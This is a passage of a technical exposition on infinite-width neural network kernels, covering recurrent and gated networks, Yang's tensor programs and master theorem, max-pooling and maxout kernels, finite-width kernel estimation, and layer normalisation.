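Later items affect the kernel more than earlier ones, so order matters. If the network used new, independent weights at each step, the kernel values for the first three pairs would stay the same, because for sequences of equal length the kernel depends only on covariances between the same steps. The value for AB and B would change, because their last items would be processed with different weights.

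Yang tested the theory on networks with 1,000 units and the error function as the activation function. The inputs were the sentences "The brown fox jumps over the dog" and "The quick brown fox jumps ...". Each word was represented by a standard vector, and the network gave one output after every word, 16 in total. The predicted $16\times16$ covariance matrix closely matched simulations. Across 100 random networks, the entries typically varied by less than a tenth of their size. In another 100,000 random networks, the joint distribution of the two final outputs fitted the predicted Gaussian.

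One large entry in the matrix compares the first sentence up to "dog" with the second up to "lazy". Those two words have quite different vectors, but the entry is large because the five words just before them, "brown fox jumps over the", are the same in both sentences.

The kernel also has a direct use outside Bayesian inference, in reservoir computing. This older method leaves a random recurrent network untrained and fits only its output weights. At infinite width, it is exactly Gaussian process prediction with this kernel.

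### Gates

Practical recurrent networks usually have gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state survives each step. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the update is

$$s_t=\bigl(1-\gamma(z_t)\bigr)\odot s_{t-1}+\gamma(z_t)\odot\phi(c_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate, and $z_t$ and $c_t$ are preactivations with separate weight matrices. The gate function $\gamma$ is normally the logistic sigmoid. A second gate, inside $c_t$, scales the old state before the network multiplies it by a weight matrix.

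The limit still exists, but its integrals get larger. Unrolling the update gives

$$s_t=\sum_{j=1}^t\phi(c_j)\odot\gamma(z_j)\odot\prod_{l=j+1}^t\bigl(1-\gamma(z_l)\bigr).$$

The value that the network wrote at step $j$ is multiplied by every later gate. Gates at different steps share a weight matrix, so they are correlated and the expectation of their product doesn't factorise. For two sequences at steps $t$ and $t'$, this expectation involves up to $t+t'$ gates. After 20 steps of each sequence, it can be a 40-dimensional integral, and Yang calls the general case "hopeless".

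The GRU kernel can be computed when $\phi$ is the error function and $\gamma(z)=\frac12(1+\operatorname{erf}z)$, which resembles the logistic sigmoid. This $\gamma(z)$ is the probability that $z$ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\frac12$ is positive, and $1-\gamma(z)=\gamma(-z)$. The expected product of gates is therefore an *orthant probability*, the probability that all components of a zero-mean Gaussian vector are positive. With two components, it is the wedge probability from the derivation of the error-function kernel. With three, it is still a sum of arcsines, but for four or more no elementary formula is known in general. The GRU kernel needs four components at the second time step, so it has no closed form from then on, but numerical routines for orthant probabilities evaluate it efficiently.

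The long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older gated design, is even harder. It applies another tanh to the gated sum, so its expectation is no longer a product of gates and the orthant trick doesn't work. In *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, Yang (2019) ran LSTMs with 1,000 units for 100 steps and propagated gradients back through the last 20. The gradient sizes predicted by the infinite-width theory still closely matched the simulated averages.

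Whether the steps share weights also matters in gated networks. Chen and colleagues had approximated recurrent networks by networks with fresh weights at every step. The approximation was excellent for simple networks and noticeably worse for gated ones. Yang proved that the theories for shared and fresh weights agree for simple recurrent networks, but not in general. His simplest counterexample is a residual network whose layers share weights.

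A linear example shows why. It starts from a state $s_0$ of variance 1 and applies $s\mapsto s+Ws$ twice, with $\sigma_w^2=1$. With fresh weights at each step, the variance doubles each time and ends at 4. With one shared $W$, the result is $s_0+2Ws_0+W^2s_0$. The three terms are uncorrelated, so the variance is $1+4+1=6$. The term $Ws_0$ arises once in each step, and because the two copies are identical, their sum has variance 4, whereas two independent copies would give 2. The same can happen whenever a state sums contributions from several steps, as a gated state does.

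### Tensor programs

Yang carried out the conditioning argument once for every computation that a small formal language can express, so we don't have to repeat it by hand for each new architecture. Such a computation is called a *tensor program*. The February 2019 paper introduced the idea, and *Tensor Programs I* simplified it later that year. According to *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), a later paper in the series, the first formulation was too cumbersome to build on.

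A tensor program has three types of variable:

- A-variables are random $n\times n$ matrices with independent Gaussian entries of variance $\sigma_W^2/n$. They represent the weights.
- G-variables are vectors of length $n$ that become Gaussian in the limit, such as preactivations and biases.
- H-variables are vectors of length $n$ that a coordinatewise function produces from G-variables, such as activations. They need not be Gaussian.

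Two operations create new variables. Matrix multiplication takes a matrix $W$ and a vector $h$ and returns the G-variable $Wh$. The other operation applies a function $\phi$ to several vectors, coordinate by coordinate, and returns the H-variable $y$ with $y_i=\phi(g^1_i,\dots,g^k_i)$. Adding vectors and multiplying a state by a gate are special cases. A program can use the same matrix any number of times, but it has no loops, so a recurrent network has to be written out for a fixed number of steps.

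Here is the simple recurrent network on a sequence of three items, written as a program. It starts with the matrix $W$ and the Gaussian vectors $Ux_1$, $Ux_2$, $Ux_3$, $b$ and $a$. It uses $Ux_t$ rather than $x_t$ because $x_t$ has a fixed dimension and isn't random. In the right-hand column, $Z^y$ is a random variable that describes a typical coordinate of the vector $y$.

| Line | Operation | Typical coordinate in the limit |
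|---|---|---|
| 1. $s_1=\phi(Ux_1+b)$ | coordinatewise function | $\phi(Z^{Ux_1}+Z^b)$ |
| 2. $g_2=Ws_1$ | matrix multiplication | Gaussian with variance $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[(Z^{s_1})^2]$ |
| 3. $s_2=\phi(g_2+Ux_2+b)$ | coordinatewise function | $\phi(Z^{g_2}+Z^{Ux_2}+Z^b)$ |
| 4. $g_3=Ws_2$ | matrix multiplication | Gaussian with variance $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[(Z^{s_2})^2]$ and covariance $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[Z^{s_1}Z^{s_2}]$ with $Z^{g_2}$ |
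| 5. $s_3=\phi(g_3+Ux_3+b)$ | coordinatewise function | $\phi(Z^{g_3}+Z^{Ux_3}+Z^b)$ |

The output is $a\cdot s_3/\sqrt n$. To get the kernel for two sequences, we add the lines for the second sequence to the same program, using the same $W$, $b$ and $a$.

The column on the right follows from one rule for covariances. For two vectors $Wh$ and $W'h'$,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Z^{Wh},Z^{W'h'})=\begin{cases}\sigma_W^2\,\mathbb E[Z^hZ^{h'}] & \text{if } W \text{ and } W' \text{ are the same matrix}\\ 0 & \text{if they are different matrices.}\end{cases}$$

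The new Gaussians are also independent of the vectors the program started with. The expectation on the right involves only earlier lines, so we can work through the program from top to bottom.

Other architectures take a similar form. In a convolutional network, each position has its own vector, with one coordinate per channel, and each filter offset has its own matrix. Batch normalisation is a coordinatewise function of the vectors for all the inputs in a batch. Layer normalisation and attention need a slightly larger language that also allows scalars computed by averaging over coordinates.

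### The master theorem

Let $g^1,\dots,g^M$ be all the G-variables in a program. Yang's master theorem states that for any function $\psi$ that doesn't grow too fast,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\psi(g^1_i,\dots,g^M_i)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb E\,\psi(Z^{g^1},\dots,Z^{g^M})$$

with probability 1 as $n\to\infty$. This is a law of large numbers for networks. Averages over units behave as if the units were independent samples from one Gaussian vector, even though the units interact at every step.

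Choosing $\psi$ as the product of two activations gives $s\cdot s'/n$, the average needed for the output kernel. The outputs then converge to a Gaussian process by the same argument as for a single hidden layer, provided the output weights $a$ are independent of everything else and the program uses them only at the end.

The growth condition applies to $\psi$ and to all coordinatewise functions in the program. Each must satisfy

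$$|\phi(x)|\le e^{C\|x\|^{2-\varepsilon}+c}$$

for some positive constants $C$, $c$ and $\varepsilon$. This guarantees that the function has a finite mean and variance under any Gaussian distribution. Polynomials and $e^u$ qualify, but $e^{u^2}$ does not, because its mean is infinite once the variance of $u$ reaches $\frac12$. The functions need not be smooth or even continuous. The condition is much weaker than the linear bound that Matthews and colleagues needed for dense networks, which excludes even $u^2$.

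Yang simulated a simple recurrent network, a GRU, a transformer and a dense network with batch normalisation, using 100 random networks at each width from 32 to 8,192. The distance between the finite-width kernel and its limit fell like $1/\sqrt n$.

### Backpropagation and transposed weights

The NTK needs gradients, and backpropagation computes them with the transposes of the weight matrices. Write $ds_t$ and $dh_t$ for the gradients of the output with respect to $s_t$ and $h_t$, multiplied by $\sqrt n$. In the recurrent network,

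$$ds_T=a,\qquad dh_t=\phi'(h_t)\odot ds_t,\qquad ds_{t-1}=W^\top dh_t.$$

These are again matrix multiplications and coordinatewise functions, so we can append them to the program. However, $W^\top$ contains the same random numbers as $W$, and the covariance rule above doesn't apply to a matrix and its transpose.

Researchers had long ignored this problem by making the *gradient independence assumption*, which replaces $W^\top$ in the backward pass with an independent copy. Schoenholz and colleagues found in 2017 that the assumption gives good predictions, although it looks false. In *Tensor Programs II*, Yang (2020) gives a simple check for when it is safe. The output weights must have mean zero, be drawn independently of all other parameters, and not be used anywhere else in the network. This works because every path from $W$ to $W^\top$ runs through the output layer, so the correlations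 between the two matrices are multiplied by an output weight and average to zero.

The assumption only treats the backward weights as independent of the forward weights. If the backward pass uses $W^\top$ several times, as in a recurrent network, those uses remain correlated with each other.

Yang's counterexample violates the check by averaging the units of the last layer instead of weighting them randomly. The first hidden layer outputs 1 for every unit. The second computes $h=W\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones and $\sigma_w^2=1$, and squares each coordinate. The output is the mean of the squares. Multiplied by $n$, the gradient with respect to the first layer is

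$$2W^\top h=2W^\top W\mathbf 1.$$

The expected value of $W^\top W$ is the identity matrix, so each coordinate has mean 2 and variance 4. Treating $W^\top$ as an independent copy gives the same variance but a mean of 0. This error carries over to the NTK. If the first layer has trainable biases, their contribution is proportional to the mean square of these coordinates, which is $2^2+4=8$ rather than 4.

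For networks like this one, Yang notes that sending the widths to infinity one at a time, as Jacot and colleagues did, gives a different result from letting them grow together. Global average pooling in an image classifier causes no problem, because it averages over positions and a random output layer follows it. Averaging over units does cause one, but a limit still exists, and the February 2019 paper gives corrected equations for it.

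If a network passes the check and its activation functions have derivatives that grow at most polynomially, its NTK at initialisation converges to a deterministic limit. The limit is a sum over all parameters. A matrix that the network uses several times contributes one term for every pair of uses, and each term is a covariance of gradients times a covariance of activations. For the simple recurrent network with one final output, most of these terms vanish. Two gradients are uncorrelated unless they have passed through $W^\top$ the same number of times, so only steps at equal distances from the ends contribute. What remains is the recursion for dense networks:

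$$\Theta(t,t')=K(t,t')+\Theta(t-1,t'-1)\cdot\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)],$$

with $\Theta=K$ if $t$ or $t'$ is 1, and one more such step for the output layer. This also has a closed form for ReLU and the error function.

In the earlier example, the NTK ranks the pairs differently. Relative to its value for identical sequences, it is 0.480 for AB and CB, which share their last item, and 0.510 for AB and AC, which share their first. A shared first item now gives the larger value because it makes the two sequences' first states identical, and gradient descent adjusts the shared parameters through both steps.

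These results concern initialisation. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) adds that in the infinite-width limit the NTK stays fixed during training for any architecture that a tensor program can express. This assumes the scaling of weights and learning rates from the first section. With other scalings, the same framework describes limits in which the network learns features.

### From an expectation to a formula

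For nearly every standard architecture, tensor programs establish that the infinite-width limit exists and that one fixed kernel describes it. The master theorem identifies the Gaussian expectation to compute, but not whether it has a closed form. The dimension of the integral depends on how many Gaussian vectors enter one coordinatewise function. A simple recurrent network needs a two-dimensional integral, while the dimension for a GRU grows with every time step.

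So the theorem doesn't provide a program that takes any architecture and returns its kernel. Yang published code for four NNGP kernels: the simple recurrent network, the GRU, the transformer, and the dense network with batch normalisation and ReLU. The NTK code covers the same list except the GRU. Each kernel required its own derivation. For the recurrent networks, Yang replaced the usual tanh with the error function because its integrals have closed forms.

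### The error at finite width

The master theorem has no error bound. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, supply one for the forward pass. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance between samples from two distributions when we are free to choose how to pair the samples. For all the vectors in a program jointly, each divided by the square root of its length, the distance from the limit is at most

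$$C\sum_m\frac1{\sqrt m},$$

where $m$ runs over the hidden widths and $C$ doesn't depend on them. For a recurrent network with $n$ units, the error is thus at most of order $1/\sqrt n$.

The proof goes through the program line by line. Given all earlier vectors, the result of a matrix multiplication is Gaussian in both the finite network and the limit. The proof builds these two Gaussians from the same random noise, so they differ only in their means and covariances. Those depend on inner products of earlier vectors, for which the proof has already established a bound at the previous lines. Applying a coordinatewise function then multiplies the error by at most a constant factor.

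That last step requires every coordinatewise function to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning its slope is bounded. ReLU, tanh and the error function qualify, but $u^2$ and the product $a\,\phi(b)$ in a gated linear unit do not. Yang's theorem covers these two cases but gives no convergence rate. Agazzi and colleagues extend the bound to some attention layers, assuming the Gaussian vectors in the limit are not degenerate.

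The rate is probably not the best possible for the outputs alone. For fully connected networks, Trevisan had already improved it to order $1/n$. The kernel of a single random network fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt n$, but the fluctuations go in both directions and largely cancel in the distribution of outputs over many networks. The constant $C$ also depends on the program, and the theorem gives no bound on how fast it grows with the number of time steps. A long sequence may need a much wider network than a short one.

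### What falls outside

The tensor program language has expanded over the years. According to *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026), the version that Littwin and Yang published in 2023 covers the training of all standard architectures with standard optimisers that update each weight separately. The length of the program has always had to stay fixed as the width grows, so results about infinitely many layers or time steps need a separate argument.

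Structured state space models, such as S4 and Mamba, are an important exception. These recurrent networks are competitive with transformers on long sequences. Their state update multiplies each coordinate by its own factor instead of using a full matrix. *On Feature Learning in Structured State Space Models* (Vankadara, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved that tensor programs cannot in general represent these models, either at initialisation or during training.

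The obstacle is the way these models set the factors. They follow a scheme called HiPPO, designed to help the state retain a long history. In one common version, coordinate $j$ of the state decays at rate $j$, and the input reaches it with a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1-e^{-\tau j}}j,$$

where $\tau$ is the length of a time step. For large $j$ this falls like $1/j$. The squared length of the state therefore approaches a finite value as the number of coordinates grows, while for an ordinary hidden vector it grows in proportion. The master theorem describes a vector by one typical coordinate, and here there is none, because the coordinates have systematically different sizes. Multiplying coordinates by separate factors is not a problem in itself. If the factors were independent random draws from one distribution, the update would be an ordinary coordinatewise product. In a short summary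 of the paper, Vankadara and colleagues also blame Mamba's selection mechanism, which makes the weights depend on the input.

These models may still have an infinite-width limit despite this result. The same paper uses random matrix theory to prove that the first output of a Mamba layer becomes Gaussian when the number of input channels goes to infinity, followed by the state size. It also derives a scaling of weights and learning rates that lets the models learn features at large width. According to the paper, a theorem as general as Yang's would require a substantial extension of the framework. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) studies feature learning in another family of recurrent models.

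## Max-pooling

Max-pooling replaces each window of positions with its largest value, separately in each channel. Image classifiers typically use windows of 2×2 pixels. Networks with max-pooling have an infinite-width limit with one fixed kernel, but a closed form is known only for windows of two positions with no ReLU next to the pooling.

Suppose the pooling comes directly after a convolution. Let $u_1,\dots,u_k$ be the preactivations in a window of $x$, and $v_1,\dots,v_k$ those in a window of $x'$, all in the same channel. The covariance after pooling is

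$$\mathbb E\bigl[\max(u_1,\dots,u_k)\,\max(v_1,\dots,v_k)\bigr].$$

The $2k$ variables are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so computing the kernel for a 2×2 window requires an eight-dimensional integral. The average-pooling kernel depends only on the covariances between the two inputs, $\operatorname{Cov}(u_i,v_j)$, but the max-pooling kernel also depends on the covariances within each window. Weight sharing between positions therefore affects the max-pooling kernel even if the network flattens its last layer.

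The limit exists by Yang's theorem because the maximum is a coordinatewise function of several vectors, meaning that each channel of the pooled vector depends only on the same channel at the $k$ positions in the window. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018) had already sketched the argument in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, with the widths going to infinity one after another. The square of a maximum is at most the sum of the squares, so the pooled values have finite variance and the central limit theorem applies. They added that computing the covariance "may require non-trivial effort".

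### Windows of two positions

For $k=2$, we can write the maximum as

$$\max(u_1,u_2)=\frac{u_1+u_2}2+\frac{|u_1-u_2|}2.$$

Let $s=u_1+u_2$ and $a=u_1-u_2$, and likewise $t=v_1+v_2$ and $b=v_1-v_2$. The expectation becomes

$$\tfrac14\bigl(\mathbb E[st]+\mathbb E[s|b|]+\mathbb E[|a|t]+\mathbb E[|a||b|]\bigr).$$

The two middle terms vanish. Reversing the signs of all four Gaussians leaves their joint distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of $s|b|$, so its expectation must be zero, and the same holds for $|a|t$. The last term follows from the ReLU formula, because $|a|=\max(0,a)+\max(0,-a)$. If $a$ and $b$ have standard deviations $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and correlation $\rho$, then

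$$\mathbb E[|a||b|]=\frac{2\alpha\beta}\pi\Bigl(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\arcsin\rho\Bigr).$$

The term $\mathbb E[st]$ is the sum of the four covariances $\operatorname{Cov}(u_i,v_j)$, so the kernel has a closed form.

As an example, let all variances be 1, let $u_i$ and $v_i$ have correlation 0.5, and let all other correlations be zero. Then $\mathbb E[st]=0.5+0.5=1$. The differences $a$ and $b$ have variance 2 and covariance 1, so $\rho=0.5$ and

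$$\mathbb E[|a||b|]=\frac4\pi\,(0.866+0.5\times0.524)=1.436.$$

The result is $(1+1.436)/4=0.609$. For two identical inputs it is 1.

This equals $\kappa_1(0.5)$ for ReLU. With any correlation $c$ in place of $0.5$ in this example, the formula simplifies to $\kappa_1(c)$. Average pooling would give a relative similarity of 0.5.

A shift by one position also gives 0.609. If the window of $x$ contains independent values $(u_1,u_2)$ and the window of $x'$ contains $(u_2,u_3)$, the covariances again add up to 1. The correlation of the differences is now $-0.5$, but its sign does not affect $\mathbb E[|a||b|]$.

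### Larger windows

The derivative theorem for dual activations shows why this method stops at two positions. Its proof works for any pair of variables in a larger Gaussian vector, so

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\operatorname{Cov}(u_i,v_j)}\,\mathbb E[\max(u)\max(v)]=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial\max(u)}{\partial u_i}\,\frac{\partial\max(v)}{\partial v_j}\right]=P_{ij}.$$

The slope of $\max(u)$ with respect to $u_i$ is 1 if $u_i$ is the largest value in its window and 0 otherwise, so $P_{ij}$ is the probability that $u_i$ and $v_j$ are both the maxima of their windows. This happens when the $k-1$ differences between $u_i$ and the other values in its window are all positive, and so are the $k-1$ differences for $v_j$. $P_{ij}$ is therefore an orthant probability of dimension $2(k-1)$.

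The NTK depends on the same probabilities because max-pooling passes the gradient only to the position with the largest value. The NTK entry after pooling is $\sum_{i,j}\Theta(i,j)\,P_{ij}$. In the example, $P_{11}=P_{22}=\frac13$ and $P_{12}=P_{21}=\frac16$. If the convolution is the first layer, $\Theta=K$ and the sum is $2\times0.5\times\frac13=0.333$.

We can also recover the expectation itself from orthant probabilities. Integrating by parts twice gives

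$$\mathbb E[\max(u)\max(v)]=\sum_{i,j}\operatorname{Cov}(u_i,v_j)\,P_{ij}+\text{terms with orthant probabilities of dimension }2(k-2).$$

For $k=2$, the extra term is $\alpha\beta\sqrt{1-\rho^2}/(2\pi)$. In the example it equals 0.276, which brings the total to $0.333+0.276=0.609$.

To see how hard orthant probabilities are, change variables so that the Gaussians become independent. The orthant then turns into a cone, and its probability is the fraction of all directions that lie inside it. In two dimensions the cone is a wedge, as *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation* (2011) explains, and the fraction is its angle divided by $2\pi$. In three dimensions it cuts a triangle out of a sphere, and the area of a spherical triangle depends only on the sum of its angles. The formulas, which *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau in Normal and Contaminated Normal* (2010) lists,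 are

$$\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac18+\frac1{4\pi}\bigl(\arcsin\rho_{12}+\arcsin\rho_{13}+\arcsin\rho_{23}\bigr).$$

In four dimensions the cone cuts out a spherical tetrahedron, whose volume is not a simple function of its angles. The same paper's formula for this case contains a one-dimensional integral. *The volume formulas for a spherical tetrahedron* (2010) expresses the volume with the dilogarithm, a special function that equals $\sum_n z^n/n^2$ for $|z|\le1$. A window of three positions therefore has an explicit formula, but not a closed form as defined here. Higher dimensions have no general elementary formula either, although one exists for some special covariance matrices.

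Evaluating the pooling integral differently would not avoid this problem. Any four zero-mean Gaussians can serve as the differences $u_1-u_2$, $u_1-u_3$, $v_1-v_2$ and $v_1-v_3$, so differentiating an elementary formula for windows of three would give one for every four-dimensional orthant probability.

Most networks apply a ReLU before pooling, which adds two dimensions. The maximum of several ReLU outputs is $\max(0,u_1,\dots,u_k)$, so $u_i$ must exceed zero as well as its neighbours. Applying the ReLU after pooling gives the same function.

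| Window | Orthant dimension without ReLU | Orthant dimension with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 2 | 4 |
| 3 positions | 4 | 6 |
| 2×2 pixels | 6 | 8 |
| 3×3 pixels | 16 | 18 |

Pooling a 2×2 window in two steps, first within each row and then between the rows, doesn't give a closed-form kernel, because the second step takes the maximum of the row maxima, which aren't Gaussian. Adding a convolution with random weights between the two steps would make the values Gaussian again, and without ReLUs the kernel would then have a closed form, but this would be a different network.

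Numerical integration is possible for a single pair of windows. According to *On the connection between orthant probabilities and the first passage time problem* (2021), the statistician Genz found quadrature faster and more accurate than Monte Carlo in low dimensions, but Monte Carlo more efficient above six or seven. A 2×2 window is near that boundary. The number of windows is a larger problem, because pooling a CIFAR-10 image once leaves $16\times16=256$ positions, or 65,536 pairs of windows for each pair of images. For the whole dataset, a network that later averages over positions would need more than $10^{14}$ of these integrals. A lookup table is also impractical, because each integral for 2×2 windows depends on 36 variances and covariances.

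### Maxout networks

A maxout unit computes several weighted sums of the same inputs and outputs the largest. The number of sums is its rank. *Deep Maxout Network Gaussian Process* (Liang, Tian and Cheng, 2022) derives the NNGP kernel of deep maxout networks, which contains the same integral as max-pooling. Unlike in max-pooling, the sums in a maxout unit have independent weights, so for rank $q$ the $q$ pairs $(u_i,v_i)$ are independent of each other and all have the same correlation $\rho$, as in the example above.

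They proved that the rank-2 kernel is the ReLU kernel with rescaled inputs and weight variance, but left open whether the two infinite-width networks also agree during training. The networks do agree in the NTK limit, by the formula above. For rank 2, pooling multiplies the old NTK by $2P_{11}=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\rho$, which equals $\kappa_0(\rho)$, the ReLU slope factor for $\sigma_w^2=2$. Both kernels match, so the trained networks have the same distribution of outputs.

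For higher ranks, independence reduces the $2q$-dimensional integral to two dimensions. Suppose the first pair wins in both inputs, with values $x$ and $y$. Each of the other $q-1$ pairs must then lie below $(x,y)$, which happens with probability $\Phi_\rho(x,y)$, the bivariate normal distribution function. With $\varphi_\rho$ for the corresponding density, the contribution of this case is

$$\int\!\!\int xy\,\varphi_\rho(x,y)\,\Phi_\rho(x,y)^{q-1}\,dx\,dy.$$

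A similar integral covers the case where the two maxima come from different pairs. Liang and colleagues evaluated both integrals on a grid, tabulated the result as a function of $\rho$, and interpolated. This shortcut doesn't apply to max-pooling in images, where neighbouring positions share weights and usually have overlapping input patches, so the pairs are correlated with one another.

In their experiments, the kernel almost always beat finite maxout networks. With 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a rank-4 kernel reached 58.95% accuracy, compared with 55.66% for a ReLU kernel and 56.11% for the best finite maxout network. On handwritten digits, the kernels had practically equal accuracy.

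However, the comparison with ReLU is weak evidence for maxout. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the best maxout kernel had rank 2 and beat the ReLU kernel by 2.2 percentage points, even though a rank-2 maxout kernel is a ReLU kernel. That gain must come from input scaling, tuning or data preparation, and part of the gain at 45,000 images may as well. The networks were also fully connected, so the results provide little evidence about pooling over positions.

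### Estimating the kernel from finite networks

When the integral is too hard, we can estimate the kernel by running random networks. Draw $M$ networks with $n$ channels in each hidden layer, and let $y_c^{(m)}(x)$ be the value of channel $c$ in network $m$ after pooling. For one pooled position per channel, the estimate is

$$\hat K(x,x')=\frac1{Mn}\sum_{m=1}^M\sum_{c=1}^n y_c^{(m)}(x)\,y_c^{(m)}(x').$$

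This method requires only a program that runs the network, so it is no harder to apply to max-pooling than to average pooling. In a 2018 paper, Novak and colleagues introduced it for convolutional kernels that required too much computation to evaluate exactly or had no known formula.

The estimate has two kinds of error. The first is sampling noise, whose variance is proportional to $1/(Mn)$ for well-behaved activation functions. In the two-position example, the product of the two maxima has a standard deviation of 1.11 in a single channel. The estimate of 0.609 therefore has a standard error of 0.011 with 10,000 channels in total, and 0.0011 with a million. The noise is the same whether these channels belong to a few wide networks or many narrow ones.

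The second error is a bias that depends only on the width $n$, so drawing more networks doesn't remove it. A network with one hidden layer has no such bias, because its preactivations are exactly Gaussian with the right covariance at any width. In deeper networks, the covariance that enters a layer varies between networks. The next layer's covariance is a nonlinear function of it, and the average of that function differs from its value at the average covariance.

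Novak and colleagues had no formula for the bias, but a second-order expansion suggests that it shrinks like $1/n$ where the function is smooth. The squared bias would then be of order $1/n^2$ and the variance of order $1/(Mn)$, so the bias should start to dominate only when the number of networks $M$ becomes comparable to the width $n$. In their experiments, the total error was nearly constant for a given $Mn$, so the bias was small. Using more networks of smaller width saves memory, but may take longer and increases the bias.

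The estimate also needs enough channels for the prediction formula, which inverts the kernel matrix. The estimated matrix for $m$ training inputs is a sum of $Mn$ matrices of rank 1, so it is singular if $Mn<m$. When $Mn$ is close to the rank of the kernel matrix, the inversion amplifies the noise, and Novak and colleagues saw validation accuracy drop in this range. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, we would therefore want far more than 50,000 channels in total.

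Novak and colleagues could run the earlier convergence test, from the Neural Tangents paper, on a 28-layer wide residual network because that network uses average pooling, so its exact kernel can be computed. They estimated a $100\times50$ block of kernel values between CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 8×8 pixels. For both the NNGP kernel and the NTK, the estimate approached the exact values, and the bias was again small relative to the variance. Nobody can run the same check for a deep network with 2×2 max-pooling, because there is no exact kernel to compare with. The best available test is whether the estimate stops changing when the width doubles.

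### Average pooling as a substitute

Researchers usually change the network to avoid max-pooling. Neural Tangents includes layers for average and sum pooling, over windows or over all positions, but not for max-pooling. It does include the absolute value, the only nonlinear function in the two-position formula.

In *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020) based the Myrtle kernels on a fast image classifier by David Page, but removed batch normalisation and replaced max-pooling with average pooling. They reasoned that it is unclear how to model the original components in a kernel or what benefit doing so would bring.

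Finite networks can do well without max-pooling. The ten-layer Myrtle network, which uses only $3\times3$ convolutions, $2\times2$ average pooling and ReLUs, reached 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Shankar and colleagues trained it with flipped, cropped and partly masked copies of the images. They did not report results for the same network with max-pooling, so this result doesn't measure how much accuracy, if any, the network loses by using average pooling instead.

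They left open whether missing components such as max-pooling explain why kernels do worse than trained networks. Max-pooling can't be the whole explanation, because without data augmentation their ten-layer network reached 91.2% and the corresponding ReLU kernel 87.5%, although both used average pooling. Whether a max-pooling kernel would do better than 87.5% is unknown.

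## Layer normalisation and batch normalisation

A normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each value and divides by a standard deviation, which keeps values at a similar size from layer to layer. Layer normalisation, common in language models, averages over all the units in a layer, separately for each input. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, averages over a batch of examples, separately for each unit. In the infinite-width limit, the number of units goes to infinity but the batch stays finite. Layer normalisation therefore divides by a constant and has closed-form kernels whenever the activation function does. Batch normalisation divides by a random number, and its kernel depends on the whole batch.

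### Layer normalisation

For preactivations $h_1(x),\dots,h_n(x)$, layer normalisation computes

$$\hat h_i(x)=\frac{h_i(x)-\mu(x)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\varepsilon}},\qquad \mu(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_i(x),\qquad \sigma^2(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(h_i(x)-\mu(x)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a wide network the $h_i(x)$ behave like independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $K(x,x)$. By the law of large numbers, $\mu(x)$ tends to 0 and $\sigma^2(x)$ to $K(x,x)$. With $\varepsilon=0$, the layer divides every preactivation by the constant $\sqrt{K(x,x)}$, and the NNGP kernel becomes

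$$K_{\text{LN}}(x,x')=\frac{K(x,x')}{\sqrt{K(x,x)\,K(x',x')}}.$$

Layer normalisation replaces the covariance between two inputs' preactivations with their correlation. If the preactivations have variances 4 and 1 and covariance 1, normalisation changes the covariance to $1/\sqrt{4\times1}=0.5$ and both variances to 1. A ReLU layer with $\sigma_w^2=2$ and no biases then gives a kernel value of 0.609, compared with $2\times0.609=1.218$ without normalisation.

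For ReLU networks without biases, layer normalisation only removes the input lengths, because the correlations do not depend on them. It has a larger effect with the error function, where the correlation in the earlier example becomes 0.466 at any input scale.

RMS normalisation divides by the root mean square of the units without subtracting their mean. Applied to preactivations, it has the same limit as layer normalisation, since the mean vanishes anyway. After an activation function the two differ. Holzmüller and Schölpple point out that RMS normalisation then only rescales the kernel at each layer. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean activation $m(x)=\mathbb E[\phi(u)]$, so with $C(x,x')=\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]$ the kernel is

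$$\frac{C(x,x')-m(x)\,m(x')}{\sqrt{\bigl(C(x,x)-m(x)^2\bigr)\bigl(C(x',x')-m(x')^2\bigr)}}.$$

For ReLU, $m(x)=\sqrt{K(x,x)/2\pi}$. A preactivation correlation of 0.5 then becomes 0.609 with RMS normalisation and $(0.609-1/\pi)/(1-1/\pi)=0.426$ with layer normalisation. The layer normalisation in Google's Neural Tangents does not subtract $m$, and it raises an error if an activation function comes directly before the layer.

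In a network with positions, layer normalisation usually treats each position separately, so $K(a,b)$ is divided by the standard deviations at position $a$ of $x$ and position $b$ of $x'$. The code also allows averages over positions or examples, as long as they include the channels. Without the channels, the average has finitely many terms and does not converge to a constant as the width grows. Batch normalisation and instance normalisation, which averages each channel over the pixels of one image, both have this problem.

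### The NTK under layer normalisation

The NTK update requires the derivative of the layer. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) writes it as

$$\frac{\partial\hat h}{\partial h}=\frac1{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}\Bigl(I-\frac{yy^\top}{\|y\|^2+n\varepsilon}\Bigr)\Bigl(I-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Bigr),$$

where $y$ is the vector of preactivations after subtracting their mean. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient from the layers above by this matrix. One bracket removes the gradient's component along $y$, and the other removes its component along the vector of ones. The random weights above the layer make the gradient point in an essentially random direction among $n$ dimensions, so each component has only about $1/n$ of its squared length. At infinite width both brackets have no effect.

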